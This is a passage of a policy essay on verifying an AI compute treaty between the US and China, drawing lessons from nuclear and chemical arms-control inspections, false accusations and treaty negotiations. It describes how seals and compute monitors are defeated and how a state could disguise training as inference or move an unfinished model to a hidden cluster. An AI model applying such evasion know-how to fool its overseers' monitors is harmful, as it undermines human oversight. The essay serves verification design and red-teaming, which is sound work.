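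The inspectors did even worse at checking the recovered uranium and plutonium, because they had to use the host's laboratories. Plant staff rigged 187 of the 504 measurements, and the inspectors caught seven, or about 4%. They caught most of the seven because rigged equipment broke down or somebody made a mistake. In one case, a technician who did not know about the deception mentioned in front of the inspectors that a part had been changed the night before. Three professional scientists then faced 12 rigged measurements and caught none. By the formula above, their true detection rate could still have been as high as 22%.

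The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency called the 4% "a substantial risk for the evader". That is reasonable, since a state that took this risk on each of 50 rigged measurements would have an 85% chance of getting caught at least once. But the plant staff improved as the test went on, and a state would practise before the inspectors arrived. The agency recommended that inspectors analyse samples only in a laboratory they completely control.

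Weighing everything that went in and came out did not help either. In the worst case, the inspectors' totals differed by 800 pounds, which was only 3% of the weight of a batch of weapons but 93% of the weight of the nuclear material in it.

The exercise took 43 person-years. *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), a memo to the commissioners of the US Atomic Energy Commission, records that the commission's staff had expected the test to be of doubtful value. The results suggest it was useful, since without them negotiators might have assumed that trained officers could tell a bomb from a dummy by looking at it. The disarmament agency wanted another full test, with the actual buildings, procedures and types of weapon, before any foreign inspectors came.

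### Hundreds of seals

Proposals for monitoring AI often rely on seals to protect meters and enclosures. A seal is supposed to show that somebody has opened a container, not to keep people out. An attacker defeats it by opening and resealing the container without leaving signs that an inspector would notice.

Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, report that they learned how to defeat all 94 kinds of seal they studied. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, added another 198. According to Johnston and colleagues, by 2005 the team had beaten at least 20 seals in use for nuclear purposes. Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that defeating a seal took between three seconds and two hours, with an average of four minutes. Each extra dollar in the price of a seal added less than a second. Across 244 designs, the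 median attack took 43 seconds and needed about $5 worth of tools and supplies.

Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, says that no seal can "pass" an assessment and that an assessment which finds no weakness is worthless and needs redoing. A treaty's designers can still have grounds for accepting a seal, because a red team has two jobs. The first is to look for methods of attack, and finding none suggests that the team was not good enough. The second is to measure how often each method gets past trained inspectors, and there a long run of failed attacks is evidence in the seal's favour.

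Johnston's team worked in 12 steps, and the last four were to perfect the attacks, demonstrate them, and rigorously test both the attacks and the countermeasures. Clients rarely wanted those four steps because they cost a lot and embarrassed the managers responsible for security. The team's work is therefore strong evidence that a skilled attacker can defeat almost any seal, but weaker evidence about how often inspectors would miss the tampering. Johnston does not conclude that seals are useless, because simple, cheap changes to a seal or to how people use it almost always make tampering much easier to detect.

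### Rehearsals in Norway and Jordan

Most arms control exercises since then have rehearsed procedures instead of measuring error rates. In 2009, Britain and Norway practised dismantling a nuclear weapon in Norway, using a radioactive cobalt source in place of the weapon material. They swapped roles, so the Norwegians had to protect the secrets of an imaginary nuclear power while the British inspected it without seeing them. The exercise was a good way to find out where managed access causes trouble, but one run of one scenario cannot show how often a cheater would succeed.

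The organisation preparing to police the ban on nuclear tests held a much larger exercise in Jordan in late 2014. For five weeks, 40 inspectors searched almost 1,000 square kilometres near the Dead Sea for signs of a simulated underground explosion. Afterwards, the organisation's head, Lassina Zerbo, said it was hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from the organisation. The exercise showed that the team could move its equipment to a remote place and work there for weeks. But it tested only a single attempt at cheating, for which the upper bound on the success rate is 95%. It also had no honest control, such as a search after an ordinary earthquake, so it could not measure false alarms.

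### What has been tested for AI

AI verification has had no test like Field Test 34. Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. Security experts told them that the threat was unusual because the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud company and the user might all work together against the verifier.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports one of the few trials on real hardware. The wipe is meant to assure a verifier that no half-trained model remains in a machine's memory. The machine must fill its memory with numbers computed from a starting value that the verifier supplies. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. The processor in the trial could do about 40,900 steps of the calculation in that time, but computing a missing number would take at least 65,536,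 so the machine can answer in time only if it has stored the numbers.

On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the method overwrote more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached drive. From tests on H200 hardware, Amodo Design estimates that overwriting one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, excluding the disks. Disks are much slower, and a one-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. Extrapolating from that single drive, a system with 15 terabytes could take more than 24 hours, though writing to several drives at once might reduce the time.

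Amodo Design expects less than 1 GiB (about a billion bytes) to remain unwiped, mostly because the machine needs some software to run the wipe. That is about 0.1% of a model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each. If that limit is per machine, though, a thousand machines could together hold the whole model. The verifier also has to wipe every connected machine at the same time, or the prover could move data from one to another.

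The trial measured speed, and the write-up describes no attempt to smuggle data through a wipe. Amodo Design also later corrected the first version of the results, which had left out part of the security requirement. An outside team could run a fairly cheap test by hiding a file of a given size on a server in some runs and not in others, then counting how often the verifier correctly judges whether a file was hidden.

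The people who could do such testing are starting to meet. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers gathered on 17 May 2026 alongside a computer security conference. They discussed the main technical approaches, many of which were not yet ready for use at scale. The account describes talks and discussions but no contest in which anyone attacked a working system.

The table shows how far published testing has gone.

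| Mechanism | State of testing | Who has attacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting training from a GPU's current | One chip, five disguises | Its designer |
| Detecting training from a whole site's power | Simulations and small-scale tests | Its designers |
| Provable memory wiping | Timed on a small computer and server hardware | Nobody |
| Network taps that fingerprint a cluster's traffic | Schematic design | Nobody |
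| FlashProve | Machine-checked proof and test runs | Its designers, though the code is open to anyone |
| Security features in commercial chips | In wide use | Independent researchers, who have broken several |

The network taps are the ones Cankaya and colleagues proposed. Commercial chips are the only mechanism in the table that outsiders have attacked for years, so the last row doesn't show that they are the weakest choice. The others might do no better under similar attack.

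Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes first, then red-teaming by intelligence agencies or through an international contest run by NIST, and mass production last. This order saves the time of the best attackers, who are scarce. But Johnston found that clients too often asked for an assessment only when a seal was ready for production, too late to change it. Designers could avoid this by hiring a few outsiders to attack early drawings and prototypes, and saving the intelligence agencies for the finished design.

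### Who should hear about the weaknesses

Testers who publish a weakness help anyone who wants to cheat, but if they keep it secret, the other government has only their word that the system works. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some mechanisms so that outsiders can vet them, while keeping others confidential so that a cheater has to worry about checks it doesn't know about. Johnston does not think secrecy works in the long term.

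These positions are compatible if the verifier leaves the secret checks out when it calculates the detection probability. The secret checks would also have to be outside the inspected buildings, because China could not certify that a monitor leaks no secrets without knowing how it worked.

Experts on a joint American and Chinese red team would have a reason to hide flaws that their own government could exploit. A Chinese expert who found a way past the monitor might save it for later use, and an American expert who found that the monitor leaked Chinese secrets might do the same. Washington should therefore not treat the failure of Chinese attackers as evidence that a monitor is sound, and Beijing should not treat the failure of American attackers as evidence that it is safe to install. Each government needs its own red team to look for the flaws that would hurt it. Experts from a third country,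 paid for every flaw they report, would have less reason to keep quiet, although either rival could try to recruit them.

Testers can let the public judge a test without publishing instructions for an attack. They can report their budget, the number of attempts, how many succeeded and whether the repairs held up. The two governments would want the full details, preferably once a repair is ready. If there is no repair, the choice is harder for Washington, because telling Beijing about a flaw in the monitor could show it how to cheat. Washington could strengthen its other checks before disclosing the flaw. But waiting too long is risky if both countries use the same monitor, because Beijing may already have found the flaw, and American inspectors would be relying on a device that no longer protects them.

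## Judging an alarm: false accusations and missed programmes

A monitor that has passed red-team testing will still raise alarms, and if violations are rare, most of them may be false. US officials then have to decide whether China has cheated. Governments have often faced the same decision about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They have accused countries without good evidence and missed programmes that employed thousands of people. In Iraq, a missed programme helped to cause a false accusation against the country 11 years later.

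### From the surprise of 1991 to the mistake of 2002

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, to check the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in other buildings there, which the inspectors did not visit because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a commission that President George W. Bush appointed, recounts that American intelligence agencies had not detected a coordinated programme either, and so thought in November 1990 that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the war they learned that Iraq had been trying several ways of enriching uranium and was much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected.

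Iraq ended the programme in 1991 but hid documents and equipment, and disclosed the programme more fully only in 1995. Analysts became convinced that Iraq was good at hiding things. In 2002 they worried that "they may again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991", as the National Intelligence Council put it.

That October, American intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and mobile factories for making them, and probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. After the 2003 invasion, the team that searched the country found no attempt to restart the nuclear programme after 1991, no biological stockpiles, no mobile factories and no substantial chemical stockpiles.

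The nuclear charge rested mainly on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to import in 2001. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's best nuclear experts, thought they were more likely for rockets. The tubes matched the dimensions and material of those used in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq also said they were for rockets, and the CIA called this a cover story.

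Iraq would have given that explanation whether or not it was cheating, so the explanation should not have changed anyone's estimate. Finding nothing should have made analysts less suspicious. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance of a hidden programme, and a search would find such a programme half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to 43%. Some American analysts instead took contrary evidence as a sign that Iraq was still concealing its weapons. The WMD Commission concluded that their theory about the tubes "almost could not be disproved".

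Reports that seemed to confirm one another often had the same origin. Nearly all the agencies' information about the mobile factories came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. The president's daily briefings made this worse, because a series of reports on one subject looked like growing evidence even when they all came from the same source.

It was still unclear why Iraq had asked for tubes more precise than its rockets seemed to need. The search team learned after the war that some engineers had tightened the specifications to look effective, or because they feared a demanding boss. An outsider was unlikely to guess this. A true explanation can sound less convincing than an invented one, so a verifier needs a way to test explanations.

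The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, and the analysts denied that it had. But the commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that nobody could yet tell whether the White House had caused the problem by pushing the agencies too hard. The analysts' denials are not conclusive, since people may not notice that they are giving the answer their superiors want.

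After missing a programme in 1991, the analysts needed less evidence to believe in one. This made another miss less likely but a false accusation more likely, as lowering an alarm threshold does at a reprocessing plant. Better measurements can reduce both risks, and some were available by early 2003, after IAEA inspectors had returned to Iraq and concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets.

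### The Syrian reactor

American officials still had Iraq fresh in mind when they had to judge what a large, square building in the Syrian desert was for. Satellites had photographed it for years, but Syria had disguised its shape, and the images didn't reveal its purpose. In the spring of 2007, Israel gave the United States photographs taken inside the building, which showed a reactor similar to North Korea's at Yongbyon.

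The CIA was highly confident that the building was a reactor. It had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because it had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Bush declined to bomb the reactor, and Israel destroyed it on 6 September. The CIA avoided the mistake of 2002 by separating the two judgements, and it told Bush what the evidence supported. But the warning came only when the reactor was nearly finished.

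Syria cleared the rubble and put up a new building. It allowed IAEA inspectors one visit, in June 2008, and then refused further access. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium on that visit, but the agency did not conclude until May 2011 that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor.

### The Soviet test limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side estimated the other's explosions from the strength of the seismic waves. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general form of the American formula:

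magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the site

The United States worked out A and B from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy in seismic waves, while the rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less. Without a correction, Soviet explosions therefore looked larger than they were.

The correction matters because a small error in magnitude produces a large error in the estimated yield. Suppose B is 0.8 (the real value was secret). If the correction is 0.2 magnitude units too small, every explosion appears to have about 1.8 times its true yield, so a legal test of 100 kilotons would look like one of about 178 kilotons.

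During the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, describes how the decision came about that year in *Presidential Report to the Congress* (2005). Six agencies split three to three, mainly over the size of the correction, and Reagan broke the tie. Hafemeister believes politics influenced the process, because the charge relieved pressure on Washington to accept a complete test ban.

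Supporters of the charge attributed the correction to political pressure. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced it in 1977 to make Soviet tests look legal. The need for a correction was known long before the treaty, though the timing may have looked suspicious. In 1965 the United States had exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

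Even with the right correction, random errors will make some legal tests appear to exceed the limit. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half its explosions will seem too large. When seismologists applied the same methods to both countries, about as many American tests as Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, a comparison the US government could have made without Soviet help.

In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The Americans put a cable in a hole beside the Soviet bomb and timed how quickly the shock wave crushed the cable. This gave the yield without relying on seismic waves that had crossed thousands of kilometres of rock. After also accounting properly for the geology, the United States withdrew its accusation in 1990. The original treaty called for the two sides to exchange data for calibrating the formula once both had ratified it.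 They exchanged the data only in June 1988, more than 12 years after the limit took effect, and the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990.

### Yellow rain and the anthrax leak

In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused Soviet-backed forces of using toxins against Hmong villages in Laos and Khmer Rouge fighters in Cambodia. Refugees had described aircraft spraying a yellow liquid that fell like rain and made people vomit, bleed and die. Some handed in leaves with yellow spots. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported finding fungal poisons called trichothecenes in samples from the alleged attacks and in victims' blood and urine.

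In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, a British defence laboratory, found under a microscope that a sample of the suspected weapon was mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the weapon's makers had added pollen to carry the toxin into people's lungs. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes how scientists, including Meselson, found a simpler explanation, that the spots were bee droppings. The pollen came from local plants, no two spots contained the same mixture, and the grains in one sample were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. In March 1984 Meselson and two bee experts watched wild bees in Thailand drop hundreds of thousands of identical-looking spots over about an acre. The bees flew too high to be easily seen.

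The other evidence also weakened, though the US government never withdrew the accusation. The US Army's own chemical laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes, and British, French and Swedish laboratories also found none. The Minnesota laboratory had handled large amounts of these toxins for years, so it could have contaminated its samples. The early interviewers had questioned only refugees who said they had seen an attack. When a more careful team arrived in late 1983, a man who had claimed to see attacks "with his own eyes" admitted that he had only heard about them.

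Katz and Singer (2007), in *Can an Attribution Assessment Be Made for Yellow Rain?*, reached a different conclusion after reviewing 8,529 pages of declassified documents. They point out that bees cannot explain 69 alleged attacks in Afghanistan, the many reports of other colours, or toxins in blood. They trust the evidence from before 1983 more than the later evidence, because refugees later learned that being a victim brought benefits, whereas Meselson and Robinson trust the early interviews less, because nobody had checked them.

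Katz and Singer conclude that somebody used lethal chemicals or toxins, but they cannot identify the substance, the motive or who was responsible. Even if they are right, the evidence does not support Haig's specific charge. Meselson and Robinson have the stronger case about the yellow spots and the toxins, because several laboratories tested the same claims and could not confirm them.

The two accounts also disagree about the blood and urine tests. Katz and Singer report that 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive and that every control sample was negative. Meselson and Robinson cite an Army intelligence report that lists 24 positives among 146 people but describes those people as controls. The matching totals suggest that somebody may have mislabelled one group. Katz and Singer note that the samples were destroyed, so nobody can retest them.

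While the United States was making this charge, the Soviet Union was running a vast biological weapons programme, though no evidence has emerged that it included trichothecenes. The 1972 treaty banning such weapons did not provide for inspections. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The US government suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat. Meselson, who was right to doubt the yellow rain charge, found the Soviet explanation plausible during the 1980s.

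Meselson led a team to the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The team worked out where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site on the same day. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and these settled the question 13 years after the outbreak by showing that the victims had breathed in the spores.

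### What a visit can settle

In 1998 the United States suspected that North Korea was digging a secret nuclear plant at Kumchang-ri. According to FAS's *Kumchangni*, the cavern was big enough for a large reactor, soldiers surrounded the area, and the builders were putting up power lines and a dam. A South Korean opposition politician claimed that plants there and at nearby Taechon would be able to extract enough plutonium for one weapon every six to twelve months.

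North Korea at first said that the site was for storing food and demanded $300 million for a visit. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that it later accepted food aid of about the same value instead. In May 1999, 14 Americans spent three days there, measuring and filming the tunnels. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces the US government's report, which found mostly bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The layout was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for a reprocessing plant. A second visit a year later found nothing new.

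The visits established what was in the tunnels, but not what North Korea had meant to build. According to the report, the site could still house a nuclear plant in future after substantial changes. Finding the tunnels empty also did not rule out nuclear facilities elsewhere in the country. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a uranium enrichment plant that it had built at another site.

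The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk posed a different problem, because both sides could see it. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward, since one deep inside could help guide interceptors. The Heritage Foundation reports that American intelligence missed the construction for about 18 months because it was watching known test sites. Satellites found the radar in 1983. It was 465 miles from the nearest border and faced inward, across more than 2,200 miles of Soviet territory.

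One photograph revealed the radar, but the dispute over it lasted six years. Moscow claimed that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. In 1987 Moscow let three members of Congress look inside the unfinished building, but it took a change in Soviet politics before the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation in October 1989. Hafemeister considers it a clear breach with no military significance, because the radar could have done little to help shoot down American missiles.

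### A procedure for alarms

Washington and Beijing should agree in advance on what will follow an alarm, so that neither can design the investigation to suit itself.

The first step after an alarm is to preserve the evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping records of chip use only briefly, perhaps for days, to protect secrets, especially when the checks find no discrepancies. An alarm should automatically extend that period until both governments close the case. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing data for a month costs about 0.01% as much as processing it with a large AI model, so the extension would be cheap. China can keep the encrypted data itself, as long as both sides have its fingerprints.

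A different team then runs a second test with a different instrument. The team should not know the first result, and it should also receive samples from compliant sites without being told which they are. If the Minnesota laboratory had worked this way, positive results for samples that could not have contained the toxin would probably have revealed the contamination.

The verifier then asks for an explanation. Before the answer arrives, it should write down which findings would make a violation more likely and which less likely. This makes it harder to count every answer as proof of guilt.

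If the explanation does not resolve the matter, inspectors visit. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, wants governments to see such visits as a way to clear up ambiguities, not necessarily as an accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest concentrating on the suspicious site first, for example by checking a larger sample of its work. If that is not enough, the monitoring equipment could release more information than its usual yes or no. As a last resort, the verifier's staff could read the prover's code, although this would expose its secrets.

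The report on the findings should use words with agreed meanings. In 1951 the CIA warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, later asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. American intelligence agencies now use this scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
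| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The report should also trace each piece of evidence to its origin and record any dissent. Readers of the 1987 finding of a "likely" Soviet violation could not tell that half the agencies disagreed.

### Who hears the dispute

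The United States and the Soviet Union took their disputes to the Standing Consultative Commission, which they set up in 1972. It met in private, could not impose a decision, and could not resolve the Krasnoyarsk dispute. The Heritage Foundation complained in 1987 that Washington had raised Soviet violations in the commission with minimal results.

A similar commission under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles did better with smaller problems. Hafemeister recounts that the Soviet Union had moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times, which the treaty did not allow, and changed the practice after discussions in the commission. Such a commission works well when both governments want to solve the problem, because neither has to admit guilt in public.

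The IAEA can make a public finding that does not come from a rival. Its inspectors report to the director general, who reports to a board of 35 countries, and the board can refer a violator to the UN Security Council. This process is slow. An Iranian dissident group revealed a secret enrichment plant in August 2002, but the board did not report Iran to the council until February 2006. The board referred Syria in June 2011, almost four years after the bombing, and the council took no action. Referral would be even less useful in the running example, because the United States and China can each veto a resolution.

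Baker and colleagues propose a series of steps, starting with requests for clarification and closer investigation. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. The partners could also apply part of a penalty for an ambiguous violation, so that a state cannot cheat through many small breaches that nobody can quite prove. These steps can be faster than either diplomatic process, but the treaty must still specify who may order them. For an AI agreement, the joint secretariat could start the less disruptive steps automatically, and a private commission could handle whatever remained unexplained.

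### One alarm in the running example

Suppose the power monitors on 1,000 H100s at a declared Chinese site raise repeated alarms for an hour. China has declared that the chips are doing inference, but their power use looks like training. If they are training, they will reach 10²⁴ operations in 12 days.

Suppose also that 15% of such alarms have meant cheating. The table follows one possible investigation, with invented probabilities.

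| Time after the alarm | Step | Result | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | Recompute a sample of the declared work | Everything matches | 8% |
| 1 day | Ask China for an explanation | China says it is using a new inference program | 8% |
| 3 days | Run that program on a trusted chip with the same kind of monitor | No alarm | 61% |
| 5 days | Ask for a visit within 24 hours | China refuses | 86% |

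The first result lowers the estimate only to 8%, because a cheater could train a model alongside genuine inference and, by assumption, would pass this check half the time. The explanation doesn't change the estimate, since an honest state and a cheater might both offer it. Running the program on the trusted chip is a much better test, because it should set off the alarm there perhaps 95% of the time if the explanation is true, but only 10% of the time if it is false. In the last step, an honest state protecting a secret might refuse a visit 20% of the time, and a cheater 80%.

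Washington should not wait for near certainty before doing anything, because some responses cost little. At 61%, a violation is "likely", and the secretariat could ask China to pause those chips. At the prices used earlier, idling 1,000 H100s costs about $21,000 a day, which Washington could agree to repay if China proved innocent. The pause must also cover the site's disks and network connections. Otherwise, China could copy the unfinished model to a hidden cluster of the same size and finish training it there in nine days.

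At a probability of 86%, a violation is "very likely", but about one in seven accusations made at that level would be false. If the treaty makes refusing a visit a violation, Washington can accuse China of the refusal, which nobody disputes, without having to claim that China trained a forbidden model. It could then ask the commission for an immediate meeting and begin preparing its response.

If the program had set off the alarm on the trusted chip, the chance of a violation would have fallen to about 1%. The secretariat could then close the case and teach the monitors to recognise the program. It should use recordings from the trusted chip for this, in case those from the Chinese site contain hidden training.

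## Deciding how much assurance is enough to sign

Before two governments sign a verification agreement, each knows roughly how often the system would miss a violation and must decide whether that rate is low enough. American officials and their critics have argued about this since the 1950s. Some would refuse any agreement that a determined cheater could probably evade, while others think an agreement with gaps is often better than none.

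### The case for strict verification

Paula DeSutter, who ran the US State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, agrees in *Verification and the New START Treaty* (2010) that no verification is perfect. In her view, how good it must be depends on the other side's record, how much damage cheating could do, how hard that damage would be to undo, and how far the treaty restricts the United States. The worst treaty would be one with a habitual cheater, where compliance is hard to monitor, the United States is tightly restricted, and Washington could not recover what it lost. False confidence in the checks would make such a treaty even worse, because nobody would prepare for their failure.

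People who favour strict verification give great weight to Russia's record. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, calls Russia a serial violator and lists breaches of the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and conventional forces, among others. This side also argues that a treaty binds the two countries unequally, because journalists and members of Congress would probably expose American cheating, while a closed government can hide its own. Washington might also do nothing even if it caught a violation.

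Smith, who analysed New START for Republican senators, objects that its ten warhead inspections a year covered only 2–3% of Russia's missiles. Smith argues that whether inspectors found a discrepancy or a clean result on those missiles, they could not be certain about the rest. That is true, but a sample can still make a large violation very risky. If Russia had hidden extra warheads on a quarter of its missiles, ten random inspections would have had a 94% chance of finding at least one. If it had done so on 1% of them, the chance would have been about 10%.

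Smith's complaint about breakout is harder to answer. The treaty let Russia test a missile with many warheads, deploy it with few, and store the rest for a crisis. This was legal, so better inspections would not have helped. The complaint is about the treaty's limits rather than its verification.

Smith conceded in 2020 that Russia appeared to have complied with New START. In January 2023 the State Department found that Russia had violated the treaty by refusing inspections, and a month later Russia suspended its participation. Washington easily detected the breach but could not make Russia readmit the inspectors.

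### The case against waiting for proof

Krass (1985) points out in *Verification* that evidence can prove a violation but can never prove complete compliance. A government that insists on proof of compliance can therefore always ask for more evidence. Frank Blackaby, then director of SIPRI, wrote in the book's preface that arguments about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all.

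More monitoring may not reduce suspicion. Krass describes an experiment in which students supervised two workers but could closely watch only one. Both workers produced the same amount, yet almost all the supervisors trusted the closely watched worker less, apparently because that worker might have behaved well only because of the monitoring. In the late 1950s, some American politicians took the lack of evidence of a large Soviet missile force as a sign that one was about to appear.

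Krass's reply about closed societies is only half convincing, because it does not address the fact that a closed government can hide a violation more easily. A government with tight control at home is not necessarily more likely to break its word, and it may find it easier to keep its side of a bargain. When Krass wrote, the United States had still not ratified three treaties that its presidents had signed with Moscow in the 1970s.

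The two sides also disagree about whether inspection must increase as arsenals shrink. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, argued in 1961 that it must, because ten hidden warheads matter more against a force of 50 than against 5,000. DeSutter applies the same reasoning to New START's lower limits. Krass objects that Wiesner assumed distrust would stay constant, whereas states that had begun to disarm would probably trust each other more. As evidence, Krass notes that arsenals and demands for verification had both grown since 1961, but this doesn't show what would happen if arsenals shrank.

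### Four negotiations

If a government would have refused to sign a treaty even with perfect, free monitoring that exposed no secrets, then verification was not the real obstacle.

In the test ban talks of the early 1960s, American negotiators usually wanted 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, enough to visit a fifth of the tremors that seismologists could not identify. Time's *World test ban chronology* records that Washington reduced its demand to seven in February 1963, while Moscow said it might accept two or three. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

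Suppose the Soviet Union hid ten tests among 100 unidentified tremors, and inspectors always recognised a test when they visited the site. Twenty random visits would have a 90% chance of catching at least one, seven would have a 53% chance, and three would have a 27% chance. The difference between seven and three was therefore worth arguing about, although a single hidden test would probably have escaped detection with either number. Inspectors could improve these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

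Perfect monitoring would have settled that argument and removed one of Khrushchev's worries about inspectors. He later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". But perfect monitoring would not have satisfied the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, who argued in April 1963 that the United States needed to test in all environments to stay ahead. Their opposition could have doomed a complete ban in the Senate, so verification was only one of the obstacles. The two governments instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor without inspectors on each other's territory.

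While negotiating a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, the United States asked for the right to inspect suspicious sites anywhere and at any time. It withdrew the demand after the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection, because American officials then had to consider Soviet inspectors visiting American weapons plants and intelligence sites. By then the two sides had agreed to ban this class of missile worldwide, which made monitoring easier because any such missile would be a violation. They signed the treaty that December and destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991.

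Verification did not prevent this agreement, and the original demand was stricter than Washington itself could accept. Later events partly support the strict side. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the case shows that it is dangerous to rely on a treaty after its inspections stop.

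After more than six years of talks, negotiators had a draft protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the 1972 ban on biological weapons. The United States rejected it in July 2001, saying that the protocol would not improve its ability to verify compliance and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

The first objection had substance, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous germ in ordinary equipment and clean up before a visit, and the same work may also be used to make a vaccine. But American drug companies had opposed routine visits, and the United States had pressed for weaker inspections during the talks. Two months after the rejection, the New York Times reported that the United States had secretly built a small germ plant and a model of a Soviet germ bomb, which officials described as defensive research. The difficulty of verification was probably a real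 obstacle, but so was the wish to keep inspectors out. The case is a good example of the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe between proof and secrecy.

In 1995 the UN's disarmament conference agreed to negotiate an "effectively verifiable" ban on producing more fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium) for weapons. In July 2004 the United States said that effective verification was not achievable. It said that even inspections intrusive enough to threaten important secrets, and too expensive for many countries, would not give it high confidence that countries were complying.

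The United States still wanted a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, and in 2006 it proposed a draft treaty with no international inspections. American officials had so decided that an agreement they could not effectively verify was better than none. DeSutter's bureau was responsible for verification policy at the time. In 2009 Washington went back to supporting a verified treaty. Pakistan then blocked the talks, largely because a ban on new production would lock in India's advantage in existing material. Perfect monitoring would have strengthened that objection, since it would have enforced the imbalance.

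### Comparing the treaty with no treaty

In the test-ban debate, as Burr and Montford recount, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that the United States would run a greater risk without a treaty than with one. A government can make the same comparison with explicit numbers:

expected harm with the treaty = c + v × [β × M + (1 − β) × K]

Here c is the harm the treaty does even if the rival complies, including harm from exposed secrets and false alarms. The chance that the rival tries to cheat is v, and β is the false-accept rate. M is the harm from a missed violation, and K is the harm from a detected one. The government should sign if the total is lower than the expected harm without a treaty.

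The table uses invented numbers, with c = 3, v = 20% and K = 10. In the first case, a missed violation does 50 units of harm, and the injured side can recover. In the second, it gives the cheater a lasting lead and does 500 units of harm.

| Miss rate | Harm with the treaty, recoverable loss | Harm with the treaty, lasting lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 5.8 | 14.8 |
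| 50% | 9.0 | 54.0 |
| 70% | 10.6 | 73.6 |

If the expected harm without a treaty is 10, the government should sign in the first case as long as the system misses fewer than about 63% of violations. In the second case, it can miss at most 5%. This difference is the argument for a stricter standard when a lead would last.

But without a treaty, the rival could also win that lead by racing openly. If there is a 10% chance of this, the expected harm without a treaty rises from 10 to 60, and the acceptable miss rate from 5% to 56%. A lasting lead therefore justifies a very strict standard only if the rival is unlikely to gain it without a treaty.

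Other parts of the strict case also fit the formula. If the treaty makes the government complacent, a missed violation does more harm. Raising M from 500 to 800 lowers the 56% limit to 35%. If the government responds weakly to violations it detects, K is higher. With K at 40 and an expected harm of 10 without a treaty, the government should not sign even if the system detects everything, and it needs to improve its response plan before its sensors.

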